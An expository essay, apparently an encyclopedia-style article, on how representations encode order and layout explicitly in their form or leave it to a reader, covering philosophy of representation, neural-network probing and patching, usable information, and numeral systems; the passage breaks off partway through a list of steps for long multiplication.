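# Explicit and implicit encoding of structure in internal representations: how order and layout are carried in form or left to later processing

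## Vehicles, contents and the relations between them

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a numeral stands for a number or a dot on a map for a town. Most representations come in sets, and the things they stand for have relations among them, such as one number being greater than another or one town lying between two others. A set of representations can carry these relations in its own form, as a map does when its dots lie in the same arrangement as the towns, or it can keep the items distinct and leave the relations for whatever uses the set to work out. The names in a phone book, for example, distinguish the subscribers but don't show who is taller. The same distinction applies to written numbers, to nerve cells that track an animal's position, and to the lists of numbers inside a trained neural network, where researchers now look for order and layout directly.

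A vehicle is a physical or numerical item that represents something, such as a written numeral, a dot, or the firing rate of a nerve cell. Its content is what it stands for. A reader is any later process that takes the vehicle as input and acts on it. A reader can be a person, a second nerve cell that receives signals from the first, or a piece of software.

### Four heights, recorded three ways

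Suppose Ben is 188 cm tall, Ada 171, Dov 163 and Cleo 152. "Taller than" is a transitive relation, so if Ben is taller than Ada and Ada is taller than Dov, Ben must be taller than Dov. Someone could record who is taller than whom in several ways.

One way to record the heights of four people is to cut a paper bar for each, with a millimetre of length for every centimetre of height. "Longer than" then represents "taller than", and a reader can compare two people by laying their bars side by side. Transitivity needs no separate rule, because if one bar is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If a fifth person arrives, at 167 cm, one new bar is enough to compare them with the other four. The reader still needs to know the convention that length stands for height and longer means taller. The transitivity doesn't depend on that convention,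 since lengths would be just as transitive if longer bars stood for shorter people.

Another way is to write a list of sentences: "Ben is taller than Ada", "Ada is taller than Dov", "Dov is taller than Cleo". The names are arbitrary, and the words "is taller than" express a stated relation, meaning one that a separate piece of symbolism asserts. Three of the six possible pairs have no sentence. To compare Ben with Cleo, a reader has to know that the relation is transitive, which the list doesn't state, and apply that rule twice. Nothing in the ink or grammar prevents someone from adding "Cleo is taller than Ben", which would make the list contradictory.

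In the last version the page holds only the names, and the reader has memorised a table with the answer for every pair. Asked about Ben and Cleo, the reader looks up the entry and finds "Ben". No inference takes place. Here the relation is in the reader's table, and so is transitivity, though only as a pattern across the entries, which holds if whoever filled in the table worked from real heights and made no slips. (Print the table on the page and it becomes a longer version of the list of sentences. Where one draws the line between vehicle and reader makes a difference.)

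A table that records the order of four people pair by pair has six entries with two possible answers each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Only 4! = 24 of them match a possible order, and the other 40 contain a circle. With ten people there are 45 pairs, about 35 trillion possible tables and 3,628,800 possible orders, so roughly one table in ten million is consistent. Bars of unequal length always give a possible order. Cutting them carelessly can put two people in the wrong order, but it can't produce a circle.

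### Palmer's account: intrinsic and extrinsic

The psychologist Stephen Palmer supplied the standard vocabulary for this difference. Palmer (1978), in *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, treated a representation as a correspondence between two worlds, each made up of objects and the relations among them. Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach (1983), in *A Central Problem In Representing Human Knowledge In Artificial Systems*, condensed his scheme into five things that one has to specify. For the paper bars they come out like this:

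1. The represented world: four people.
2. The representing world: four bars.
3. The aspects of the represented world that the representation models: height, and not weight or age.
4. The aspects of the representing world that do the modelling: length, and not colour, thickness or place on the table.
5. The correspondence: each person goes with one bar, and "taller than" goes with "longer than".

The third and fourth items matter, though they are easy to overlook. If the bars differ in colour, the colours represent nothing. But someone could use the same bars to record blood groups by colour, and that would be a different representation with different relations in it.

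The correspondence has to preserve at least some relations. If f(x) is the bar for person x, then x is taller than y exactly when f(x) is longer than f(y). This alone doesn't distinguish the bars from the sentences, because a complete list of six sentences passes a similar test, in that x is taller than y exactly when one of the sentences names x first and y second.

Palmer distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic representation. A representation is intrinsic when the representing relation has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents. Using the lengths of bars to represent people's heights is intrinsic, because "longer than" and "taller than" are both transitive, and neither can hold in both directions or between a thing and itself. A representation is extrinsic when the representing relation has an arbitrary structure but the represented relation does not. Using a list of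 paired names to represent who is taller is extrinsic, because "appears on the list with" can hold between any names in any combination. If the list respects transitivity, that is because someone who knew about heights imposed it.

The contrast matters only when the represented relation has constraints. Unlike "taller than", "likes" is not transitive, so Ben can like Ada and Ada can like Dov while Ben can't stand Dov. A list of sentences loses nothing here, but bars would be a bad choice because they would impose an order that these relationships don't have.

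Dirlich and colleagues compare the two kinds of representation using a puzzle from Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. The puzzle shows a grid of three rows and three columns, with a small black square somewhere inside each field and the lower right field missing. On paper, the test-taker can try each candidate piece in the gap until the pattern looks right. A symbol-processing program needs a description, so Dirlich and colleagues give each field a row x and a column y in the grid, and each black square a row x′ and a column y′ inside its field. In all eight complete fields, x′ = x and y′ = y. The same should hold for the ninth, so its black square belongs at the lower right. The picture's layout already contains these relations, but the formula is not obvious from looking at it, and Dirlich and colleagues remark that it looks like a justification invented after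 the fact. They suggest that translating the problem into symbols may take more intelligence than solving it some other way. This is a reflection on one puzzle and not an experiment, but it shows that when a representation no longer carries a relation in its layout, whoever writes the symbolic description has to find the relation and state it.

The weak spot in Palmer's definition is its reliance on the word "inherent". The word is clear enough for paper bars, since geometry rules out the circles. But a computer that stores 188 and 152 stores two patterns of electrical charge, and one is "greater" only because a circuit compares them in a particular way. The definition does not settle whether the constraint belongs to the patterns or to the circuit.

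The definitions of "explicit" and "implicit" used from here on therefore include the reader. An encoding of a relation is explicit, or carried in form, when some relation among the vehicles matches the encoded relation and a simple, fixed reader can use that match. It is implicit, or left to the reader, when the vehicles only distinguish the items and the reader has to supply the relation from a stored table, a rule or a computation. By these definitions, the bars encode height order explicitly, while the names with the memorised table encode it implicitly. The list of sentences is an intermediate case because it states the relation but leaves the reader to work out the consequences.

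Other writers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. *The Nature of Perceptual Representation*, an earlier conference paper by Palmer, called nearly everything in a picture implicit except the locations of its points, and called much of the content of a verbal description explicit. The paper also identifies a difficulty that remains however the terms are defined. When a person performs a task that requires some information, the performance doesn't readily show whether they retrieved that information from memory or worked it out on the spot. Someone who answers at once that Ben is taller than Cleo may have compared two bars in a mental image, inferred the answer from three sentences, or retrieved it directly from memory.

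### Second-order isomorphism

A representation can carry structure without resembling its object. The paper bars are misleading on this point, because tall people get tall bars. If we replace each bar with a patch of grey, darker for taller people, no patch is tall, but the order of the patches by darkness still matches the order of the people by height, and both orders are transitive. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces the idea that representations carry structure by resemblance to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without the iron or the gold.

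Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave this point its usual name, second-order isomorphism, in 1970. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match that preserves relations. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and its own representation, so that something square in the head would stand for a square. Shepard and Chipman proposed to look for a second-order isomorphism, which holds between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of "a green flash or the taste of a persimmon".

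The distinction came up again in the long dispute over whether mental images are picture-like. Amiri and Marsolek (2003), in *Depicting second-order isomorphism and “depictive” representations*, report that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that picture-like representations are explanatory only if a certain first-order isomorphism exists. Someone who accepts second-order isomorphism can drop that requirement and still say that the representations carry structure.

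Vehicles can preserve the similarities between objects to different degrees, as the four heights show. At the minimum, different people get different vehicles. Names do only this, so a reader can't infer a newcomer's height from the name Eli. A better code also preserves nearest neighbours. Ben's is Ada, Cleo's is Dov, and Ada and Dov are each other's. This lets a reader generalise, because a newcomer of 170 cm will be placed next to Ada and the reader can treat the two alike. An even better code preserves the rank order of all six distances, from the 8 cm between Ada and Dov up to the 36 cm between Ben and Cleo. Given enough items, that ranking is nearly enough to reconstruct the whole layout, apart from its size, position and orientation.

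Distances do omit orientation, though. Reversing the order of heights, so that Cleo is the tallest and Ben the shortest, leaves every distance unchanged if the gaps between neighbours stay the same. A code can therefore match the similarities among heights perfectly without specifying which end is the tall one. To answer "who is taller?", a reader also has to identify the direction in which height increases.

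### The same ideas inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. An activation vector is the list of activations at one place in the network for one input. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often thousands in all.

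A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads them and adds the result of its computation back in. The running total for a token is called its residual stream, and later layers can read what earlier ones added to it. An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information from one token to another. For each token, it scores that token's position and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and combines information from those positions according to the weights. In "Ben is taller than Ada", a head working at "Ada" could bring in information from "Ben". In terms of vehicles and readers, the vectors are the vehicles, and the heads and later layers are readers.

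The representational geometry of a set of activation vectors is the pattern of distances and directions among them. Suppose a small network gives each of the four people a separate unit: Ben is (1, 0, 0, 0), Ada is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Every pair of vectors is then the same distance apart, √2, so the geometry contains no information about height. If the network instead placed the four people along a line in order of height, the geometry would carry that order.

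Nobody can inspect vectors with thousands of dimensions directly, so researchers summarize them. One way is to plot the first two or three principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The plot may miss a property of interest such as height, which could account for only a small part of the variation. Similarity analysis comes directly from Shepard and Chipman's idea. The researcher makes one matrix of the distances between all pairs of activation vectors and another of the distances between their contents (8 cm for Ada and Dov, 36 cm for Ben and Cleo), then measures how closely the two matrices match.

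A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations. A linear probe does so with a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. Probes need careful handling because they can predict a property perfectly from vectors that contain no order. In the network with one unit per person, a linear probe with the weights 188, 171, 163 and 152 gives all four heights, but only because its weights serve as a lookup table. One check is to leave a person out of the training data. If a probe is trained only on Ben, Ada and Dov, Cleo's unit is never on during training, so the probe can't learn her height. If the four vectors lay along a line in proportion to height, three people would be enough to place the fourth.

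None of these methods shows whether the network uses what the researcher has found. To test that, researchers interfere with the calculation. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. In patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is Ada taller than Dov?" and "no" to "Is Cleo taller than Dov?". The researcher replaces the vector at "Ada" in the first run with the vector at "Cleo" from the second. If the answer changes to "no", the model was using something in that vector. It need not be height, because the patch carries over everything the vector holds about Cleo, including her identity, which a later layer could use to look up her height. A narrower test moves the vector at "Ada" only along the direction that a probe has linked to height, and checks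 whether the answer changes to "no" while the vector still identifies Ada.

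## What "explicit" means and why the reader matters

A system can have a piece of information, such as who is taller than whom, in at least four ways, and writers differ on which of these they call "explicit" and which "implicit". A separate symbol may state the information. The vehicles may carry it in their form, as paper bars do. It may follow logically from what other symbols state. Or the system may have it only as know-how, in what it reliably does.

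The philosopher Daniel Dennett named several of these in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982). *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his definition of explicit representation, which says that a system represents information explicitly only if the relevant place in it contains "a physically structured object" with a meaning, and the system has some mechanism for reading that object. Dennett calls information implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly, and potentially explicit if the system could actually derive it. These can differ, since the axioms of geometry imply theorems that nobody will ever prove. Tacit information is know-how, such as a pocket calculator's ability to add correctly without using a stored statement of the rules of arithmetic.

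The paper bars fit this scheme awkwardly. Each bar is a physical object with a meaning and a way to read it, so each person's height is explicit. But no object stands for the fact that Ben is taller than Cleo.

Know-how can take several forms. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated this aim. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, suggests several places the information might be. The program might evaluate moves by its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make early, it will turn to the queen too soon. Or good opponents might draw the queen out, in which case the information is partly in their play. The program might even contain the instruction "if it is early, deploy the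 queen" and execute it. Cummins insists that executing a rule is different from representing it, since a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. Similarly, a reader who chains sentences about height executes the rule of transitivity without necessarily representing it.

Psychologists use "explicit" in another sense, for knowledge that a person can report. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, keeps this sense separate because the visual system may explicitly represent a great deal that never reaches awareness.

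### Ball against Carey

A dispute about number shows how much can depend on which meaning of "explicit" is used. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey describes an "analog magnitude" system, shared by people and other animals, that registers roughly how many things there are. She holds that it represents approximate numbers explicitly and in an iconic format, meaning that every part of the representation stands for a part of what the whole stands for. Every part of a picture of a dog shows part of the dog, but the "og" in "dog" stands for nothing. In Carey's illustration, the symbol for 3 is a line that contains the shorter line for 2.

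Ball, in *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*, argues that this combination is impossible. For Ball, to represent something explicitly is to represent it as the kind of thing it is. A picture may record the colours at a place where a camouflaged object sits without distinguishing the object from its background. The picture then carries information about the object but does not explicitly represent it. The argument goes as follows:

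1. To represent an object as an object is to represent it in a manner in which one does not represent its parts.
2. A representation that does this is not iconic.
3. So no iconic representation represents an object as an object.
4. The same is true of other individuals, such as dots and tones, and of groups of them.
5. To represent the number of some things as a number, one has to represent those things as individuals.
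6. So no iconic representation explicitly represents a number, even approximately.

Ball supports the first step with the example of a teacup. If the handle breaks off, the viewer sees a cup lose its handle. But if the handle was already detached and only resting against the cup, with the break hidden, a viewer who knew this would see two objects separate when someone took the handle away. The two scenes looked the same beforehand, so the difference is in what the viewer took to be one object. The fifth step comes from Berkeley and Frege. The same volume is one book and several hundred pages, so its number depends on what someone is counting.

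The second step is weaker than Ball allows. He treats it as following from the definition of "iconic", but that definition requires only that each part of the picture stand for a part of the scene, not that the whole and the parts have the same status. Ball considers a related reply, drawn from the philosopher Ned Block, that what a picture represents depends partly on how later processes treat it. He answers that the brain state would then realise two different representations, an icon and a symbol, just as the sounds of "Visiting relatives can be boring" realise two different sentences. That may be right, but it makes the format depend on the reader too, since the same state is an icon or a symbol according to how other processes use it.

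Ball also discusses a neural network model of the number sense by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux. Its early layers register each object and then discard differences in size. The third layer adds up the activity, so more objects produce more activity, and each unit in the fourth layer responds when the total falls between two bounds. Ball denies that the third layer is an icon of number, because numbers have no parts, since being exactly three doesn't include being exactly two. Yet the third layer encodes numerical order explicitly in the sense of "carried in form", because larger totals go with larger numbers and a reader needs only a threshold. These claims can both be true, because Ball's is about whether the activity represents a number as a number, while the other is about whether the order of the vehicles matches the order of the contents.

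### Structure or speed

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defined explicitness by structure. In Steiner's summary, they held that information is explicit when a distinct physical symbol encodes it through its form. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, emphasised process instead. Written words are the everyday standard of explicitness. They have a location and a definite meaning, they keep that meaning when someone moves them, and anyone who knows the language grasps it directly. Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all of these properties, and treated explicitness as mainly a matter of how quickly a system can use information.

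How explicit a representation is depends on how much computation a particular reader needs to extract the information. "The fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit representation of 5 than the numeral "5", though a reader who has memorised the powers of five can retrieve the answer at once. Kirsh counts information as explicit if it can be accessed in constant time, meaning that access takes no longer when there is more material.

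Andy Clark took up Kirsh's work in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992) and argued that code and process can't be separated. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. The definition of "carried in form" also combines a structural condition (the match among the vehicles) with a processing condition (the simple, fixed reader).

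### The same information, different work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if someone could construct each from the information in the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. According to Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, Herbert Simon hoped to settle the dispute over mental images by reducing differences of form to differences in computation.

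Because "taller than" is transitive, a chain of sentences comparing each person with the next shorter one is informationally equivalent to a table that compares every pair. With a thousand people, however, comparing the tallest with the shortest takes 998 applications of transitivity from the sentences and only one lookup in the table. The paper bars are not informationally equivalent to either, because they show that Ben is 17 cm taller than Ada, which nobody can work out from the sentences or the table.

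In Larkin and Simon's geometry example, a written problem says that a line crosses two parallel lines but doesn't mention the eight angles this creates. Anyone who draws the lines can pick out the angles with little effort. But the benefit depends on the reader. On a chessboard, an expert sees an open file, a run of empty squares leading towards the opponent's side, where a novice sees only separate empty squares. Students who don't know how to infer physical facts from a diagram will find it largely useless. For this reason, Larkin and Simon count the procedures that operate on the data as part of the representation.

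The case for including the reader can now be set out in steps:

1. If someone could in principle recover a relation from a set of vehicles, then a sufficiently powerful reader can read it.
2. This is true of the bars, the sentences and even the bare names, if the reader has a table of heights.
3. So recoverability in principle does not separate explicit from implicit encoding.
4. Physical form does not separate them by itself either, because a feature such as length carries a relation only for a reader that responds to it.
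5. What differs is how much the reader has to supply, and that varies with the relation and with the reader.
6. So an encoding is explicit only for a particular relation and a particular class of readers.

Fodor would reject step 4, because he holds that a mental symbol's form is intrinsic to it and that encoding something explicitly means encoding it by that form. Steiner cites Stephen Stich's contrary view that brain states have syntactic properties because of how they interact with other states. The computer that stores heights as patterns of charge supports Stich's view, because its circuits determine which pattern counts as greater. If Fodor were right about form, the argument would stop at step 3, and his structural definition would remain available.

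### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the dependence on a reader into a formula:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here X is the vehicle and Y is what the reader tries to predict. V is the class of allowed readers, each of which takes X or no input (∅) and assigns a probability to every possible answer. If a reader assigns probability p to the true answer, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve with X, and Hᵥ(Y | ∅) is the lowest achievable without X. The difference is the usable information, or how much access to X helps the best allowed reader. The class must let a reader ignore X, so that access to X can never raise the lowest average surprise.

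Suppose Y is which of two people is taller, with all six pairs of Ben, Ada, Dov and Cleo equally likely. A reader with no input does best by giving each answer a probability of one half, so its surprise is 1 bit. A reader that compares the lengths of two paper bars is always right, so its surprise is zero and the bars provide 1 bit of usable information.

We now replace the bars with names and allow only readers that check which name comes first in the alphabet. The alphabetically earlier person is taller in four of the six pairs, so the best reader gives that answer a probability of two thirds. Its average surprise is about 0.92 bits, which leaves 0.08 bits of usable information. (Readers that compare the lengths of the names would get half a bit, because the shortest person happens to have the longest name. With only four people, such coincidences have a large effect.) Readers that may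 use a table of heights get the full bit from the names.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a single case can score below zero when a reader would have done better to ignore the input. For example, the alphabetical reader favors Ada over Ben and scores about −0.58 bits.

If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. By that measure, the bars and the names each carry 1 bit. With linear readers and a fixed amount of normally distributed error, usable information corresponds to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that a learned representation encoding Y in a highly nonlinear form can have a lot of total information about Y but little usable information.

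Processing can also increase usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but that theorem rules out only increases in Shannon's mutual information, and it still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes a transformation as making existing information easier to use without creating any new information.

However, the formula measures only what a class of readers can achieve, not whether they use a relation among the vehicles or look up each item, so the lookup-table probe and a probe that follows a line can get the same score. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample, which gets tighter as the sample grows and as the class of readers gets simpler.

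### Four test cases

Suppose a list gives the names and heights of a million people, sorted from shortest to tallest. A reader can tell which of two people is taller from their positions alone, and the next taller person is the next entry. To find someone of a given height, the reader can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain that height, and repeat, which takes about 20 steps. The list is explicit for height order, but that order doesn't help a reader find Ada by name, which may require checking all million entries.

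The shuffled list still contains every height, and a reader who has already found two entries can compare them in one step. But finding the next taller person now means checking everyone, because position no longer encodes the order. Larkin and Simon describe the same need to search in a plain list of statements with no index. The sorted and shuffled lists are informationally equivalent as records of each person's height, but they are far from computationally equivalent.

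A hash table can make a relation quick to retrieve without carrying it in form. The computer turns a label, such as a name, into a storage address by a scrambling calculation, so it can usually find a record in about the same time however many there are. Suppose each label is a pair of names and each record is the name of the taller person. The computer can then answer "Ada or Dov?" almost at once, and by Kirsh's constant-time test the relation is explicit. But the arrangement of the addresses does not reflect the order of heights. Because the table stores the relation pair by pair, a million people need about 500 billion entries, adding one person takes a million more, and a few wrong entries can produce a circle in which Ada is taller than Dov, Dov is taller than Eve, and Eve is taller than Ada.

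The last case is an encrypted computer file that holds a map. Someone with the key can recover every distance between towns, so in principle no information is lost. Someone who treats the encrypted file as a picture and measures it with a ruler learns nothing. Xu and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the original text but almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing software. The layout is not explicit in the encrypted file even for people who have the key, because they first have to decrypt it. Decryption produces a new vehicle, and the layout is explicit in that.

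### Does this make the distinction arbitrary?

Whether a relation is explicit depends on the reader as well as the representation, since a strong enough reader can find almost any relation and a weak enough reader can find none. It is still a matter of fact, just as it is a fact that sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, even though solubility depends on both the substance and the solvent. Once someone has fixed the relation and the class of readers, the number of steps or bits needed to recover the relation is definite.

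When the aim is to explain how a system works, the system determines which readers count, whereas the choice would be arbitrary if investigators could pick readers after seeing the result. A probe that a researcher adds from outside is not one of these readers. In the height network from the earlier examples, the readers are the later layers. For a chess position, the reader is a particular player, and what counts is what that player can recognise.

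Steiner raises a different worry, that defining explicitness by ease of access confuses a vehicle with the abilities of whatever uses it. His example is information confined to one module of the mind, which has physical vehicles and real effects although the rest of the system can't access it. This is a good objection to anyone who requires explicit information to be available for many purposes, but it has less force if the relevant reader can be the next stage inside the module. Steiner is also right that definitions by ease of access ignore the difference between information a system can access and information it is currently accessing.

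Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content. He allows such structures to overlap physically, so he has to tell them apart partly by their functional role, which means that his definition also depends on use.

There is still no settled standard for how simple a simple reader has to be. Comparing two lengths is surely simple enough and breaking a cipher surely isn't, but a 20-step search through a sorted list is a borderline case. Kirsh's constant-time rule would exclude the search because the number of steps grows with the length of the list. The growth is slow, though, and a list of a billion people would need only about 30 steps.

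## Numeral systems: which facts about number are in the notation

Written numerals are a good test of these definitions because the vehicle can change while the content stays the same. The Arabic numeral 447, the Roman numeral CCCCXXXXVII and a row of 447 scratches on a bone all stand for the same number, and the facts about that number are the same in every notation. But few people would choose to do long multiplication in Roman numerals. The psychologist Jiajie Zhang and the cognitive scientist Donald Norman looked for the reason in how much of the necessary information is on the page and how much the user has to remember.

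### Dimensions of a numeral

In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) classify numeral systems by their dimensions, the separate ways a numeral can vary to change its value. The simplest systems have only one dimension. A shepherd who puts down a stone for each sheep uses only the quantity of stones. Torres islanders count along the body, from fingers to wrists and so on, so their one dimension is position. One-dimensional systems suit small numbers, but a tally of 447 takes 447 strokes.

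Many written numeral systems break a number into powers of a base, such as ones, tens and hundreds, and record how many there are of each. These systems have two dimensions, a base dimension that gives the count and a power dimension that gives the power being counted. In 447, the middle digit has the value 4 on the base dimension and 1 on the power dimension (the places count from zero at the right), so it contributes 4 × 10¹ = 40. This makes large numbers much shorter to write than in a tally, where a number a thousand times larger takes a thousand times as many strokes instead of three more Arabic digits.

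Some systems add a sub-base. The Babylonians used base 60, and 59 different digit shapes would have been hard to learn. They built each digit from wedges worth 1 and corner-shaped marks worth 10. Since 447 = 7 × 60 + 27, the Babylonians wrote it with seven wedges in the left place, then two corners and seven wedges in the right. The Maya used a sub-base of 5 within base 20, and the Romans used 5 within base 10, which is why they had a symbol V between I and X.

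The physical properties that show these dimensions are nearly always quantity, position and shape. The table gives 447 in six systems. The Roman numeral is purely additive, without the later convention of writing 4 as IV. The names of the Egyptian signs come from the University of Houston's *Appendix A*.

| System | 447 | Signs | What shows "how many" | What shows the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
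| Tally | 447 strokes | 447 | quantity | no power dimension |
| Egyptian | 4 coils of rope, 4 heel bones, 7 strokes | 15 | quantity | shape |
| Babylonian | 7 wedges; 2 corners, 7 wedges | 16 | quantity, with shape separating ones from tens | position |
| Additive Roman | CCCCXXXXVII | 11 | quantity, with shape separating ones from fives | shape |
| Greek alphabetic | υμζ | 3 | shape | the same shape |
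| Arabic | 447 | 3 | shape | position |

The Greek and Arabic numerals are equally short, but only the Arabic one shows that the same count applies to two different powers of ten. Its two 4s look alike and stand in different places, so a reader can see this without knowing what a 4 is. The Egyptian numeral shows it too, with four coils next to four heel bones. The Greek letters υ (400) and μ (40) have nothing in common, so a reader has to rely on memory to separate the "four" from the "hundred" in υ.

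Multiplying 47 by ten in Arabic numerals moves the digits one place to the left without changing their shapes, giving 470. Egyptian numerals keep the quantities four and seven but change the symbols, so four heel bones and seven strokes become four coils and seven heel bones. The Greek numeral changes from μζ to υο, which has no letters in common with the original. Notes from the University of Houston list this as a disadvantage of the Greek system, but also point out that the system is compact, since 9,999 takes four Greek symbols and 36 Egyptian ones.

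### Matching the scale

Zhang and Norman's main claim depends on a classification of scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. On a nominal scale, values are only the same or different, as with shapes. An ordinal scale adds order, so one surface can be softer than another, but it does not specify the size of the steps. An interval scale, such as calendar years, adds equal steps. The year 1990 is as far from 2000 as 2000 is from 2010, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because the calendar's zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so one value can be twice another, as with quantity.

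Both "how many" and "which power" are ratio dimensions. If a notation shows a ratio dimension by a ratio property, such as the number of strokes, the reader can see the order and spacing, for example that seven strokes are three more than four. If it uses a nominal property, such as the shape of a digit, the reader can only get the order and spacing from memory. Someone who had never learned the digits could see that the two 4s in 447 match, but not whether 4 is more than 7.

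The opposite mismatch, using a ratio property to show a nominal difference, may lead readers to see an order that isn't there. Bars showing who likes whom, for example, would impose an order on those relationships. Zhang and Norman conclude that a representation is efficient and accurate when the scale of the representing property matches the scale of what it represents.

Information is external if it is in the physical properties of the notation and internal if the user has to hold it in mind. *Éclairage cognitif sur la complexité des différents systèmes de numération* (de Viviés, 2010) illustrates the contrast with a closed street. A large barrier stops any driver, while a no-entry sign stops only drivers who know the highway code, remember it and look in the right place.

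Zhang and Norman's terms "external" and "internal" roughly match "carried in form" and "left to the reader", but they apply them to whole properties, which is too coarse. They class quantity and most uses of position as external, and shape as internal. Yet de Viviés notes that people can tell two strokes from three at a glance, while 17 and 18 strokes are very hard to tell apart without counting. The order is still present in the larger groups of strokes, but human eyesight isn't good enough to pick it out easily.

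The numeral 447 doesn't show that the left end is the large end or that each place is worth ten times the place to its right, so the reader has to remember both conventions. Position can still be counted as external because a single rule covers every place, including places the reader has never needed before, whereas each digit shape has to be memorized separately. Position represents the exponent rather than the value, since each step to the left multiplies the value by ten.

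The shape of a numeral is not always entirely arbitrary. The Egyptian sign for 100,000 is a tadpole, which de Viviés connects with the countless tadpoles that hatch from one spawning. The picture may help someone remember the value, but it doesn't show that the sign comes between the pointing finger for 10,000 and the astonished man for a million.

### Adding

To add XXVII and XV, a reader can combine the numerals and put the signs in order, which gives XXXVVII. Two Vs make an X, so the answer is XXXXII, or 42. This works because the value of an additive numeral is the sum of the values of its signs. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, write this as a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ, where each a is the fixed value of one sign. Combining the signs of two numerals therefore adds their values. The reader still needs to know how to regroup, but six rules are enough for the signs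 from I to M: five Is make a V, two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, and so on.

Writing 27 and 15 side by side gives 2715, not their sum. In a place-value system with base p, the value of a numeral is aₙ × pⁿ + … + a₁ × p + a₀, so to add two numerals the reader has to add the digits that share a place and carry whenever a sum reaches p. For 27 + 15, the reader recalls that 7 + 5 is 12, writes the 2, and adds the carried 1 to the 2 and the 1. The reader has to memorise 45 such sums for the digits 1 to 9, even knowing that order makes no difference. But writing one numeral beneath the other lines up the places, so the reader doesn't have to work out which digits to add together.

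Greek numerals require more memorization. To add κζ (27) and ιε (15), the reader has to know that ζ + ε = ιβ and that κ + ι + ι = μ. The second fact is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in tens, but it looks nothing like the same sum in ones, β + α + α = δ. De Cruz and colleagues describe a trade-off in which having 27 signs makes the numerals short but gives users more signs and more sums to learn.

### Comparing and sorting

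Sizes are easier to compare in Arabic notation than in Roman. Any three-digit Arabic integer is larger than any two-digit one, provided there are no leading zeros, so a reader can pick the larger number by length alone when the lengths differ. This doesn't work in Roman numerals, where XXXVIII (38) has seven signs and C (100) has one. In Arabic notation, only about 18 per cent of the pairs of different numbers from 1 to 999 differ in length. For the rest, the reader has to find the first place where the digits differ and then rely on the memorised order of the digit shapes.

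A computer that sorts numerals as text puts "10" before "9" because it compares characters from the left and "1" comes before "9". Page 10 of a scanned document can therefore appear ahead of page 9. The usual remedy is to write "09", which lines up the places from the left and makes numerical order explicit in the order of the characters, up to 99. Padding also gives every numeral the same number of characters, so length no longer shows that 10 is larger than 9.

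Sorting additive Roman numerals like words in a dictionary, with I, V, X, L, C, D, M as the alphabet, always puts them in order of size: VIIII comes before X, and XXXVIII before C. A computer that uses the ordinary alphabet sorts them incorrectly because it puts C before I. Greek numerals up to 999 sort by size in ordinary Greek alphabetical order, once three obsolete letters are restored to the alphabet. The shapes of the letters still don't show their order, so readers must supply it from memory, but anyone who could recite the alphabet already knew it.

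Whether a number is even is another matter again. With tallies the reader has to pair off or count the strokes. De Cruz and colleagues point out that in decimal or binary notation the last digit is enough. It is enough because ten and two are even, and not because of place value as such. In base 3, four is 11 and five is 12, and the reader has to add up the digits to see which one is even. For an additive Roman numeral the test is to count the Vs and Is together, since every other sign has an even value: XXVII has three of them, so 27 is odd. (The last decimal digit is the remainder after division by ten, and a code made of several such remainders is a residue code.)

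A notation can make one relation explicit and leave another implicit. Additive Roman numerals show which values are summed, but their length doesn't indicate relative size. Arabic numerals show a number's order of magnitude, but the reader has to know which digits stand for larger values.

### Multiplying

Zhang and Norman use multiplication to compare systems more closely. Long multiplication repeats one small operation, which is to multiply a term of one number by a term of the other. They divide it into five steps. For the 4 in the tens place of 447 and the 2 in the tens place of 27, these are:

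1. Get the powers: 1 and 1.
2. Add the powers: 1 + 1 = 2.
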